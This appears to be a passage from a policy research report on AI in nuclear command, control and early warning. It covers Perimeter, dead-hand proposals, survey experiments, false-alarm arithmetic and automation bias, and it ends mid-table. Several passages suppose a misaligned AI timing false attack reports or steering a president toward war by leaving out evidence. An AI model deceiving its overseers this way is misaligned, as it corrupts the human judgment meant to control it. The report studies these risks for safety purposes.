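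The Soviet answer, Perimeter, relied more on machinery. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009), an article in *Wired*, reports that the system lay semi-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. If its seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors then detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, it would check for a working link to the war room of the General Staff. If the link was up, and between fifteen minutes and an hour passed with no further sign of attack, the system would shut down, because officials who could order a counterattack were presumably alive. If the link was dead, launch authority would pass at once to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

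Three officers in that bunker were then to fire small command rockets, which would fly across the country and launch the remaining missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Strangelove redux* (2019). Beudot adds in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the rockets would broadcast launch codes from about thirty miles up, and that the silos would open even if their crews were dead. American missile crews could stop a launch if enough of them refused, but once Perimeter's rockets had taken off, a launch did not require the agreement of anyone at the silos.

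Soviet planners apparently considered going further, with a version that had nobody in the bunker. According to a blog post on Daily Kos (2009), they drew it up but dropped it because they thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision. A blog post is weak evidence, but the account fits the other descriptions of the finished system.

Most of the public detail about Perimeter comes from a few former Soviet insiders, especially Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the rocket forces who visited the bunkers in the early 1980s. The published accounts therefore agree partly because they share a source. The system's basic design seems fairly well established, but its present condition does not. Thompson told ABC News in 2009 that Perimeter was still in place at a lower level of alert (ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). A decade later Viktor Yesin, who commanded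 Russia's rocket forces in the 1990s, said in an interview that it had been improved and was working. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says only that it "may still be active in some form". An article in War on the Rocks mentions media reports that it now uses AI but does not confirm them. None of these sources establishes whether officers still staff the bunker, which matters most for human control.

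### Whether the officers in the bunker count as human control

An officer who fires the command rockets is a human who could refuse. That would satisfy the sentence agreed in Lima, which requires only human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It would also satisfy the 2024 American law, with its principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a launch. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, reads that phrase as implying that a commander with delegated authority must be personally involved in the decision.

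Perimeter fits less easily with the promise that Britain, France and the United States made in 2022, which covers all actions critical to informing and executing a decision. In Perimeter, a machine determines that an attack has happened and that the leaders are gone. It then moves launch authority from the head of state to a duty officer without anyone's approval, and few actions could be more critical than that. A government defending such a system could reply that a person had switched it on beforehand and that the officers made their own checks. The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* says the officers confirmed that the General Staff or the Kremlin had activated the system, that contact with the leadership was lost, and that the sensors showed a nuclear strike. But the system's rules had already tested for the same three things, so the officers were mostly rechecking its results with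 its own data.

Some of the Americans who worked on the promise may not think it covers this case. Chris McGuire, who suggested a pledge of this kind while working at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that a person has to make the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. Once the weapons were flying, he expected delegated decisions, perhaps including some by AI. Perimeter acts only after a nuclear explosion on Russian soil, so his reading might allow even a version without officers. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, whose commitment applies "in all cases" and covers ending nuclear use as well as starting it.

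SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) confirms that states share no definition of human control that would settle the question, so a more useful test is whether the officer could realistically decide against a launch. Perimeter's officers would have had a dead telephone line, sensor readings and a checklist, and Thompson points out that soldiers are trained to follow checklists. When he asked Yarynich what he would do alone in the bunker, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button." His uncertainty is the best argument for counting the officers as a safeguard. If an earthquake and a communications failure had satisfied the rules, an officer might have doubted the readings and waited, whereas a fully automatic system would have launched. But the officers would have had no one to consult and no independent evidence, so their control was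 about the weakest that the term can cover.

### The case for an American dead hand

The best-known proposal for an American system came from two specialists in nuclear deterrence, Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They start from what they call attack-time compression, the shrinking of the time a country has to respond to an attack. Missiles had already cut that time from hours to minutes, and newer weapons could cut it further. Lowther and McGiffin cite an estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive with no warning. Lowther and McGiffin fear that a president would be unable to detect the attack, decide on a response and send the order in time, and that an enemy who knew this might be tempted to strike.

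Lowther and McGiffin discuss four remedies. The United States could build forces able to survive a first strike and retaliate later, or adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack coming. It could also put its own fast weapons near its rivals so that they would feel the same danger and agree to arms control. The fourth remedy is an AI-based command system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance, and direct the forces.

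They stress that this would be much more than a dead man's switch, because the system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. This makes the proposal more dangerous than Perimeter. Perimeter's rules required a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil and a broken link to the leadership, which are unlikely to both appear by mistake. The proposed American system would act on a warning, before anything had exploded, and warning systems have produced false alarms. Because it would judge threats and select responses, it could also be misaligned, whereas Perimeter's fixed rules could only be faulty or badly chosen.

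The general argument for automation is that it makes retaliation certain. The strategist Thomas Schelling imagined a "little black box" that would respond automatically to an enemy's actions. The more automatic the response, he argued, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions". Such a box deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. Yarynich later called the secrecy utter stupidity, according to a column in West Hawaii Today (2012).

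But Yarynich also described a purpose that Perimeter could serve even if it was kept secret. He and another of Thompson's sources said it was meant to restrain Soviet leaders (WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*). A leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This may be the best argument for a dead hand, because it would make a false warning less likely to cause a launch. A ban on automated launch could therefore remove some protection on the indirect path. Lowther and McGiffin's version would not provide this benefit, because it would not wait for an explosion before launching.

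In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) replied that the new Russian weapons change little. The Avangard, a hypersonic glider released from a missile, is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ICBM, so leaders would have more time, although they wouldn't know exactly where it would land. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, can threaten coastal cities but can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been for decades.

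He also doubted that an automated system would have the information it needed. An adversary would feed false data to American sensors before a war, then attack the sensors and communication links once the war began. A system that reacted to every gap or oddity in the data could launch by mistake, while one designed to ignore them might be no better than the people it replaced. AI has become far better at handling ambiguous information since O'Brien wrote, so his general doubts about computers are somewhat less convincing now. But a better model still can't recover readings from a destroyed satellite, and nobody can test it in a real nuclear war.

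O'Brien suggested cheaper ways to make sure that someone could still give the order, including mobile command posts, backup communications, and an Air Force One that can refuel in flight. Submarines could also carry letters of last resort, as British ones do. The letters would reassure a president that retaliation was still possible after a decapitation strike, as Perimeter was supposed to reassure Soviet leaders, and would leave the launch to a crew. Tom Nichols of the US Naval War College criticized the proposal more harshly, mainly because removing people from the launch decision could lead to an accidental launch.

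Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, complained that critics had misrepresented the article. He wrote that AI was one of four options and that its present limits might not last. He added that people demand perfection from AI but not from humans, who make mistakes under stress, and that layers of safeguards could protect against errors by either. He also wrote that competition with Russia and China might force the United States to adopt technology its leaders swore never to use. In March 2024, he and McGiffin returned to the subject in War on the Rocks with *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*.

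Lowther is right that the original article was more cautious than its title. It conceded that AI had failed many times and that no system could learn nuclear war by practice, as a computer learns Go. His point about human error is also fair. But O'Brien's alternatives address the same fear without handing the launch decision to a machine, and the article never showed that they would fail.

McGuire told ChinaTalk that automation would offer the United States minimal benefit for substantial risk, because the country has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and trusts its crews to carry out an order. He thinks Russia has Perimeter because it trusts its people less, so an automated system might suit it better. The case for automation in the United States would look stronger if submarines became easy to find, because the country would then depend more on weapons that it has to fire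 quickly. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that better sensors and AI will make submarines findable within five to ten years, while Vaddi doesn't think this is close.

### An experiment on automated threats

The American debate is about deterring a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, raise the possibility that a state could also use automation offensively, to take territory and frighten others out of resisting. Such threats are normally hard to believe because carrying them out invites nuclear retaliation. A leader might back down at the last moment, but a computer would carry out the threat unless someone had programmed it not to. Handing over the decision is like throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken, where the first driver to swerve loses.

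They tested this idea with surveys in Britain. The scenario is set in 2030, when Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russia's AI would launch automatically if its warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both versions said that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

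The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents from the general public, about half of whom read each version. Those who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear strike, if NATO crossed the line, about 12 percentage points higher than the other group did, and the risk that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake 13 points higher. They were also less willing to cross the line; 20 percent strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group.

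For the second survey, of about 1,060 people in February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 they surveyed 117 members of parliament. Each MP first read a vaguer warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, and then both nuclear threats in random order. *Out of the Loop* gives the averages:

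| Threat | Estimated chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | Opposition to crossing it, on a seven-point scale | Estimated risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague warning | 34.3% | 2.5 | Not asked |
| Nuclear threat, Putin decides | 38.5% | 2.8 | 26.3% |
| Nuclear threat, automated | 39.1% | 3.0 | 28.2% |

Automation did not significantly change how likely the MPs thought a nuclear strike or an accident was, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing Putin's line, or roughly ten people in this sample. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, since no one can bargain with it. MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented machine would give them a better excuse for backing down.

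Automating the nuclear threat had a modest effect on MPs, moving them about half as far on the seven-point scale as making the threat explicit did. The surveys also left out a large practical difficulty by telling respondents that intelligence agencies had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to convince its enemy of this, but the enemy can't inspect a dead hand, just as it can't verify a promise not to build one.

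But other results make automation look more tempting. Schwartz and Horowitz expected the automated threat to make the public more afraid of Russia and more willing to spend money on defense, both of which would be bad for Russia, but they found no significant effect on either. And if politicians elsewhere share the MPs' view that automation adds little risk of accidents, fear of an accident may not keep them from automating launch.

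### Whether the promises changed anyone's plans

The experiment suggests that automation can give a state an advantage, at least in a crisis like the one in Estonia, so a promise not to automate rules out something a leader might want. Without that advantage, the promise would only describe what the state would do anyway. The temptation to automate is greatest when a leader wants to frighten another country with an automatic launch system, but the leader would have to announce the system, which would openly break the promise. A secret system for retaliation would be much easier to combine with a public commitment to human control.

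Schwartz and Horowitz write in *Out of the Loop* that international agreements might be one remedy, and they list China, France, Britain and the United States among the countries that have committed to human control of launch decisions. Russia, the country in their scenario, is not among them. Its later statement that people play a "decisive role" would not clearly rule out an automated launch system.

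However, there is no sign that any government that made a promise had been planning to automate its launch decisions. The three Western governments described their promises as long-standing policy, and Sullivan said in Lima that the United States and China were not responding to any such plan. McGuire recalls that when he first suggested the American pledge, Pentagon officials found it "weird" and asked why anyone would do that. He thinks the pledge got into the posture review almost because the officials had more pressing concerns. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), a survey by a retired American general, found no evidence that any nuclear state, including those that have promised nothing, intends to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures.

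The public evidence is limited because governments hide their nuclear procedures. The United States concealed for decades that it had delegated authority to commanders, and China's plans are especially hard to judge from outside. As far as is publicly known, the commitments have not led any state to cancel a program or change a design, and Russia has not said that it will retire Perimeter.

The value of the commitments therefore depends on whether they hold when a government wants such a system. Shanahan considers automated launch well understood and relatively easy to forbid, and the temptation is still small for a country with secure submarines and reliable crews. If the commitments hold, they prevent a faulty or misaligned AI from starting a nuclear war using launch authority that a government gave it. They do not address unauthorized access to launch systems by a person or an AI, which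 is a matter for fail-safe reviews of the nuclear forces.

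## AI in early warning and attack assessment

Early warning means detecting a possible missile attack, and attack assessment means deciding whether it is real, how large it is and where it is heading. These are the first steps on the indirect path, where AI could cause a war by misleading a president, or prevent one by exposing a false alarm that people would have believed.

### What the software would do

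The simplest job is classification. A satellite records a sudden source of heat, and a program trained on past examples classifies it by whether it looks like a missile, a space rocket, a fire or a patch of sunlight. Northrop Grumman, a defense company, was developing software for the US Space Force in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile, according to Agahi. The aim was to reduce false tracks. A program could also compare the heat from a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in a sensor's readings that suggest the sensor is broken.

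AI can also combine data from many sources, which the military calls fusion. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for software to turn "fragmented sensor data" into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports that the unit wants this picture fast enough to drive operational decisions. The unit complained that existing tools have trouble distinguishing objects that fly close together. This is a serious weakness because a missile can release decoys along with its warheads.

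AI is entering the systems that predict missile launches and pick out what to disable. Action against a missile before it takes off is known as "left of launch", a phrase The New Republic traces to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy. It now covers sabotage and cyberattacks as well as air strikes. Predicting a launch is more ambitious than detecting one, and a prediction is much harder to check. Infrared satellites and radars can both observe a missile in flight, but the evidence for a future launch is indirect, such as trucks leaving a base or a change in radio traffic, and an exercise can produce the same signs. Acting on a mistaken prediction would also mean starting the war. Even if the United States never attacked on the basis of a prediction, an adversary that expected it to might fire first.

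### What American officials have asked for

In October 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, told a military intelligence conference that the command was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" to help leaders respond to complex and urgent situations (Cotton, 2024, *2024 Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference keynote address*). He also complained that his staff struggled with incompatible data formats, waited a long time for permission to operate new systems and still entered too much data by hand.

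Cotton, the officer responsible for American nuclear forces, insisted that people would always make the decision. In the same speech, he called AI imperative and asked for research into the "cascading effects of AI models", unexpected behaviors, and the "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". His request suggests that the military did not yet understand how AI could indirectly affect nuclear decisions.

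A month later he was more specific about surveillance. TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025) reports that he wanted AI to save "terabytes of data that would otherwise hit the floor", and to speed up work on intelligence products and on the status of his own forces. He promised that the command would never have anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

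On a 2025 panel covered by TWZ, Major General Ty Neuman, the planning director of the Air Force command that runs the ICBMs and bombers, said that AI "has to be part of" the next command system, mainly because of its speed. He expected it to choose the safest route for a launch order through a network that an enemy might have partly compromised. He also wanted a human in the loop, because AI is only as good as its data and could not be relied on to flag corrupt data.

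Neuman's two arguments are in tension. He wants AI because there will be too much data for people to process, and he wants people to make sure the data is right. But an officer who cannot process the data cannot check much of it in a few minutes. The officer would need a separate, simpler source to compare with the software's result, such as a radar screen that does not depend on the same software.

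Admiral Richard Correll, who succeeded Cotton in 2025, has continued the push for technology. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) quotes his aim of using "data advantage, for decision advantage". In written answers before his confirmation, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*, he said that "non-traditional sensors" could make warnings more accurate, but his answers on missile warning did not mention AI.

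The committee's questions also indicate that Strategic Command is responsible for the integrity of the warning and assessment system, while US Space Command has the sensors, the Missile Warning Center and the system that fuses the data. This division is awkward because Strategic Command has to vouch for warnings but does not control the software where AI would most likely be used.

### What the Pentagon is paying for

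There is less public evidence of AI in American nuclear warning than these speeches might suggest. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) said in June that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating its AI work on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Its example of continuing progress on the nuclear side was cybersecurity for the command system. No public source shows that a machine-learning program now decides what counts as an incoming missile in the warning that reaches the president, although such a program could well be secret.

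The publicly visible spending is on missile defense, above all Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned shield against missile attack. Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force, awarded 20 agreements to 12 companies in late 2025 and early 2026 for its orbital interceptor program. The command argues that tracking systems and interceptors "must be integrated with Artificial Intelligence" because new missiles are fast and maneuverable. Senior officers also see a key role for AI in Golden Dome's command-and-control system, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*. The Defense Innovation Unit's fusion project is also for missile defense, and in September it was still only a request for proposals.

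These programs could still affect nuclear warning. Correll told the Senate that Strategic Command and Space Command were working together on Golden Dome requirements that include warning and attack assessment, so software bought for missile defense may also be used for nuclear warning. A missile defense crew that reacts to a false alarm may waste an interceptor, so its software should accept some false alarms to avoid missing a warhead. Nuclear warning software should accept fewer, because a president who reacts to a false alarm may start a nuclear war, and submarines could still retaliate after a missed warning.

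Outsiders know much less about Russia and China. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) describes both, like the United States, as racing to add AI to nuclear command systems to process more information faster, but it names no program in either country. China's warning system is fairly new (Vladimir Putin said in 2019 that Russia was helping to build it), so its operators have had fewer years to learn how it fails. This could make them slow to trust it, or it could make software that is supposed to sort out the errors more attractive.

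### Why most alarms would be false

How much an alert should worry a president depends on how likely an attack was before the alert. Suppose that on an ordinary day the chance of a real attack is 1 in 100,000. The warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm once every 1,000 days. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the arithmetic works. Over 100,000 days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alert would be real only about 1 percent of the time. As a formula:

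chance that an alert is real = (chance of attack × detection rate) ÷ (chance of attack × detection rate + chance of false alarm)

For the ordinary day, this is 0.0000099 ÷ (0.0000099 + 0.001), or just under 1 percent.

In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000 per day. An alert from the same sensors would then be real about half the time.

Suppose AI makes false alarms ten times rarer. Or suppose the government keeps the old system and adds a second check that confirms 99 percent of real attacks but only 1 percent of false alarms. The table gives the chance that an alert is real. With a second check, it counts only alerts the check has confirmed.

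| Warning system | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1% | 50% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 9% | 91% |
| Original system with an independent check | 50% | 99% |
| Original system with a check that shares its faulty software | 1% | 50% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms, with a check that shares the faulty software | 9% | 91% |

The better software helps a great deal, but on an ordinary day nine out of ten alerts would still be false. Adding an independent check to the old system helps more. If both checks depend on the same faulty software, however, the second repeats every mistake of the first and adds nothing. Even if only one in ten false alarms came from a fault that both checks shared, a confirmed alert on an ordinary day would be real about 8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the checks were fully independent.

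A government that buys AI for its warning system could therefore make confirmed false alarms more common, even if it reduces false alarms from each sensor. With the original software and an independent check, a false alarm would get past both about once in 100,000 days, or 274 years. If the government replaced the software behind both checks with a single AI model that makes a tenth as many false alarms, each sensor would look far more reliable in tests. But every remaining false alarm would pass both checks, which would happen about once in 27 years, ten times as often as before.

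The example also assumes that false alarms come at random, but a crisis could bring more of them as both sides move forces and jam each other's equipment. A misaligned AI with the goal of starting a war, or an enemy hacker, could also time a false report for the moment when leaders were most likely to believe it. A program that only sorts heat signatures has no goals, so misalignment is a concern mainly for general models that combine sources or summarize intelligence. A low rate of false alarms in peacetime would be poor evidence of how those models would behave in a crisis.

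### The 1983 false alarm

In September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty at the warning center outside Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought the United States would not begin a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new, and the ground radars showed nothing. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of rocket engines.

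Petrov used information that the satellites could not give him. He had a view of how likely an attack was before the alert, and he gave weight to a check that worked on a different physical principle. Agahi similarly argues that today's AI may detect a launch well but lack the political and military context to judge whether it is a threat. This is truer of a program trained on heat signatures than of the general models of 2026, which could probably work out that a first strike of only five missiles would be strange. Someone would still have to ask the model and give it the secret information that officers have.

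It would be a mistake to rely on every officer to doubt a false alarm as Petrov did. He later put his confidence that the alarm was false at about fifty-fifty, and another officer might have passed the warning on. Soviet engineers afterwards fixed the problem by comparing the readings with those of a satellite in a different orbit, which software can do well. Automation bias may also make an officer who has seen years of accurate reports slower to doubt the system than Petrov, whose system was new and untrusted.

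### Too few attacks to learn from

A machine-learning program learns from examples, and there are no examples of a nuclear missile attack. Satellites have recorded many missile tests, space launches and conventional missile strikes. From these real data, a program can learn what a rocket engine looks like from orbit, but not how hundreds of ICBMs would look while the enemy was also jamming radars and attacking satellites. Engineers have to simulate such an attack, and the simulation includes only what they thought to put in it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) warns that some of the risks of AI in nuclear systems are inherent in machine learning. Dependence on past examples is likely one of them, since a larger model does not supply the missing data. Two programs from rival companies could also share a blind spot if both had trained on the same simulations.

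False alarms have been rare, and their causes have varied. In 1979 a training scenario got into the live computers at NORAD. In 1980 a faulty chip put false missile counts on American screens. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight for missile launches, and in 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Training a program on the first three would have done little to prepare it for the fourth. The two American alarms began inside the computers, so a better classifier for sensor data would not have prevented them. Fusion software, which combines data from different sensors, adds more places where such a fault can start.

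Because false alarms are rare, it is also hard to test whether AI has reduced them. To be 95 percent confident that a system raises fewer than one false alarm in 10,000 days, testers would have to watch it for about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without seeing one. Replaying old sensor recordings would be faster, but it would only test for causes of false alarms that are in the recordings. If the supplier updated its model twice a year, the system would also keep changing during the test. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* points out that past safety reviews assumed technology could be adequately tested and would behave largely as designed, and that these assumptions may not hold for AI.

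### Whether AI would buy time

There is still a serious case for using AI in early warning. Shanahan notes that many experts who worry about AI in nuclear command also think it could be stabilizing in some contexts, for example by detecting and tracking an adversary's forces more consistently. Software can check the angle of the sun, the state of a satellite and the schedule of announced space launches within seconds of an alert. An ICBM attack might leave roughly thirteen minutes for assessment and decision, so saving even two of them would be valuable.

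AI can shorten only the part of the process in which people interpret data and explain it to each other. It cannot extend the range of the ground radars, so it cannot make them confirm an attack sooner. Leaders might also come to trust an AI's reading of the infrared data so much that they stop waiting for the radars. They would gain several minutes but lose the independent check, which in the example is worth more than a tenfold cut in false alarms. Correll's extra sensors might preserve an independent check by providing a second source of data sooner, as long as separate software analyzed it.

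Faster warning may not give leaders more time to think. The Arms Control Association expects AI-enabled warfare to reduce the time for human judgment. The Nuclear Threat Initiative questions what human control means if events move so fast that people have to rely on AI to keep up. The president gets the extra minutes only if the government decides to allow it, for instance by keeping the decision deadline unchanged and using the time for more checking. Military planners who value speed, as Neuman does, might use those minutes to act sooner.

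AI seems most useful in early warning when it gives officers reasons to doubt an alarm. A program that tells an officer that a sensor is broken, or that the "missile" is probably sunlight, makes a mistaken launch less likely. If the program is wrong and the attack is real, the United States may lose ICBMs but still has its submarines. AI is much more dangerous if it merges the infrared and radar data before anyone has seen them separately, because officers would then have one conclusion that looked like two independent ones. The same company might sell both kinds of program, and a promise of human control does not distinguish between them.

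### Which commitments cover this step

The 2022 promise by the United States, Britain and France covers early warning because it includes the word "informing". Russia's statement about the nuclear field and the General Assembly's resolution are also broad enough to cover it, but the Lima sentence is not. Neither the safeguards that Congress listed in 2024 nor the Senate's proposed ban clearly covers software that only reports what sensors detect.

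The Arms Control Association suggests technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Such firebreaks could stop an AI from acting on a false alarm, but the AI could still report the false alarm to a president.

Even where a commitment covers warning, a government could keep it by having an officer approve the result of two checks that run on the same faulty software. The American practice of requiring two independent kinds of sensor gives more protection against a false alarm, but no president has promised other countries to maintain it. The practice also dates from a time when different sensors could be expected to fail in different ways. If the same AI model processed the data from both, a single flaw in the model could corrupt both results.

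## AI advice and the leader who acts on it

A leader deciding whether to use nuclear weapons relies on the warning system and on staff who summarize intelligence, draft options, rank them and estimate how the enemy would respond. AI can help with each of these staff tasks. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, his 2025 analysis of the costs and benefits, Herbert Lin of Stanford University imagined an extreme case in which AI does everything from reading the satellite data to making a confident recommendation, and the leader who receives it is the only person involved. Lin points out that this arrangement would technically satisfy a promise to keep a human in the loop, even though the leader would know only what the AI had reported.

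If a leader ordered a nuclear launch because an AI advised it, the decision would still satisfy the statement on human control that Biden and Xi agreed to in Lima in 2024. The 2022 joint commitment by the United States, Britain and France would require a few more people to be involved, but they might only have to pass on the AI's output.

### How advice shapes the choice

A president can't read thousands of intelligence reports, so someone has to decide what to leave out. If a model writes the summary, the reader usually can't see what is missing. Suppose twelve reports describe missile trucks leaving a base and a thirteenth mentions a scheduled exercise. A summary that left out the exercise would contain no false statements, but it would alarm the president much more than one that included it.

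AI might let planners put together a large new strike during a crisis, when they now have too little time to do so. The president could still reject every option they presented, but would probably start from those options. If engineers had built the planning software to maximize the number of targets destroyed, it might produce five strikes of different sizes and no plan for waiting a day.

To rank a small strike above a delay, an AI program has to compare different kinds of risk, such as the risk of losing some missiles and the risk of a wider war. This comparison is a political judgment, but the program's designers or its training data would have determined it in advance, and the president might see only the final ranking.

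A leader's decision also depends on what the enemy would do next. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* argues that the Pentagon should use language models to study how a conflict might escalate, because nuclear strategy is about predicting an adversary's response in situations that have hardly ever occurred. The lack of precedent is a good reason to want help, but it also makes the help hard to evaluate, because nobody can compare a forecast of how Xi Jinping would answer a nuclear strike with past cases. Shanahan considers wargames and exercises crucial but insufficient for understanding AI's effects, since no current simulation captures the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

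The president keeps full authority in all four tasks, but a misaligned AI could still steer the president toward war without lying. It could omit the report about the exercise or the option to wait, and an omission is harder to notice than a false statement.

AI may also reduce the number of people who could notice a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how an American army corps used the Maven targeting system with only twenty people and performed comparably to a targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly brought senior commanders information in minutes rather than hours or days. These were conventional operations, but a nuclear staff that shrank in the same way would have fewer people who might recognize an outdated map or remember a similar false report.

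### A false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's mistake nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how the military circulated an intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. Planes were in the air and an armed team was getting ready to board when officials looked into the report more closely. They found that an analyst at a special operations command had written it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

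Lillis and Cohen's CNN story relied on four anonymous sources, as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) contrasts public alarm about malicious AI with the lack of interest in this incident, in which people were supervising the AI. Biddle's headline goes too far, because China might have answered a boarding with a protest, and many more decisions would have stood between a boarding and a nuclear war. But Biddle is right that the case deserves attention. Officials learned about the chatbot only just before the planned operation, so most of the people who prepared for it probably thought they were relying on a human analyst.

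The officials caught the error, and it probably helped that a cargo ship moves slowly. A president told of incoming missiles would have only minutes to respond. The analyst was working outside the nuclear command system, on a question about cargo, so the promises about nuclear launch decisions did not apply to the report. If the boarding had led to a battle and then a nuclear crisis, the chatbot would have helped cause the crisis without any government breaking those promises.

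### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Kahn and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice from a machine, as when an officer passes on a false warning. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the machine raised no alert, as when an officer ignores a growing crisis because the software's summary shows nothing alarming.

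People can also distrust a machine too much, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 that involved too much trust in automation and killed three people. The tracking and identification software of Patriot air defense missiles failed, and the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed to the deaths.

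More accurate software could make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A government would let only a very reliable program advise a president, so its staff would seldom see the program fail. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that people who often work with AI may stop monitoring it closely and hesitate to override it. The center wants decision-makers to have tools for evaluating the AI's analysis.

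### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest experiment on this subject in a military setting. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Sweden. Participants used the shape of an airplane's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly hidden planes, with seven or ten seconds for each.

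After most answers, the participant received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time when they received a recommendation. Among those advised by the algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20 percent chance of switching. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with a moderate background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Many senior officials who have used chatbots but never studied how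 they fail may belong in the middle group.

When the adviser was well tested, people switched most often for a human, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI. They seem to have trusted an AI still in testing more than a human at the same stage.

These numbers measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. Some of the recommendations were correct, and the participants needed help because, on average, they got only 2.65 of the five practice planes right, hardly better than guessing. The survey also took place in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot.

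Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they separated good advice from bad, and looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the visible parts of the plane.

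| Result | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
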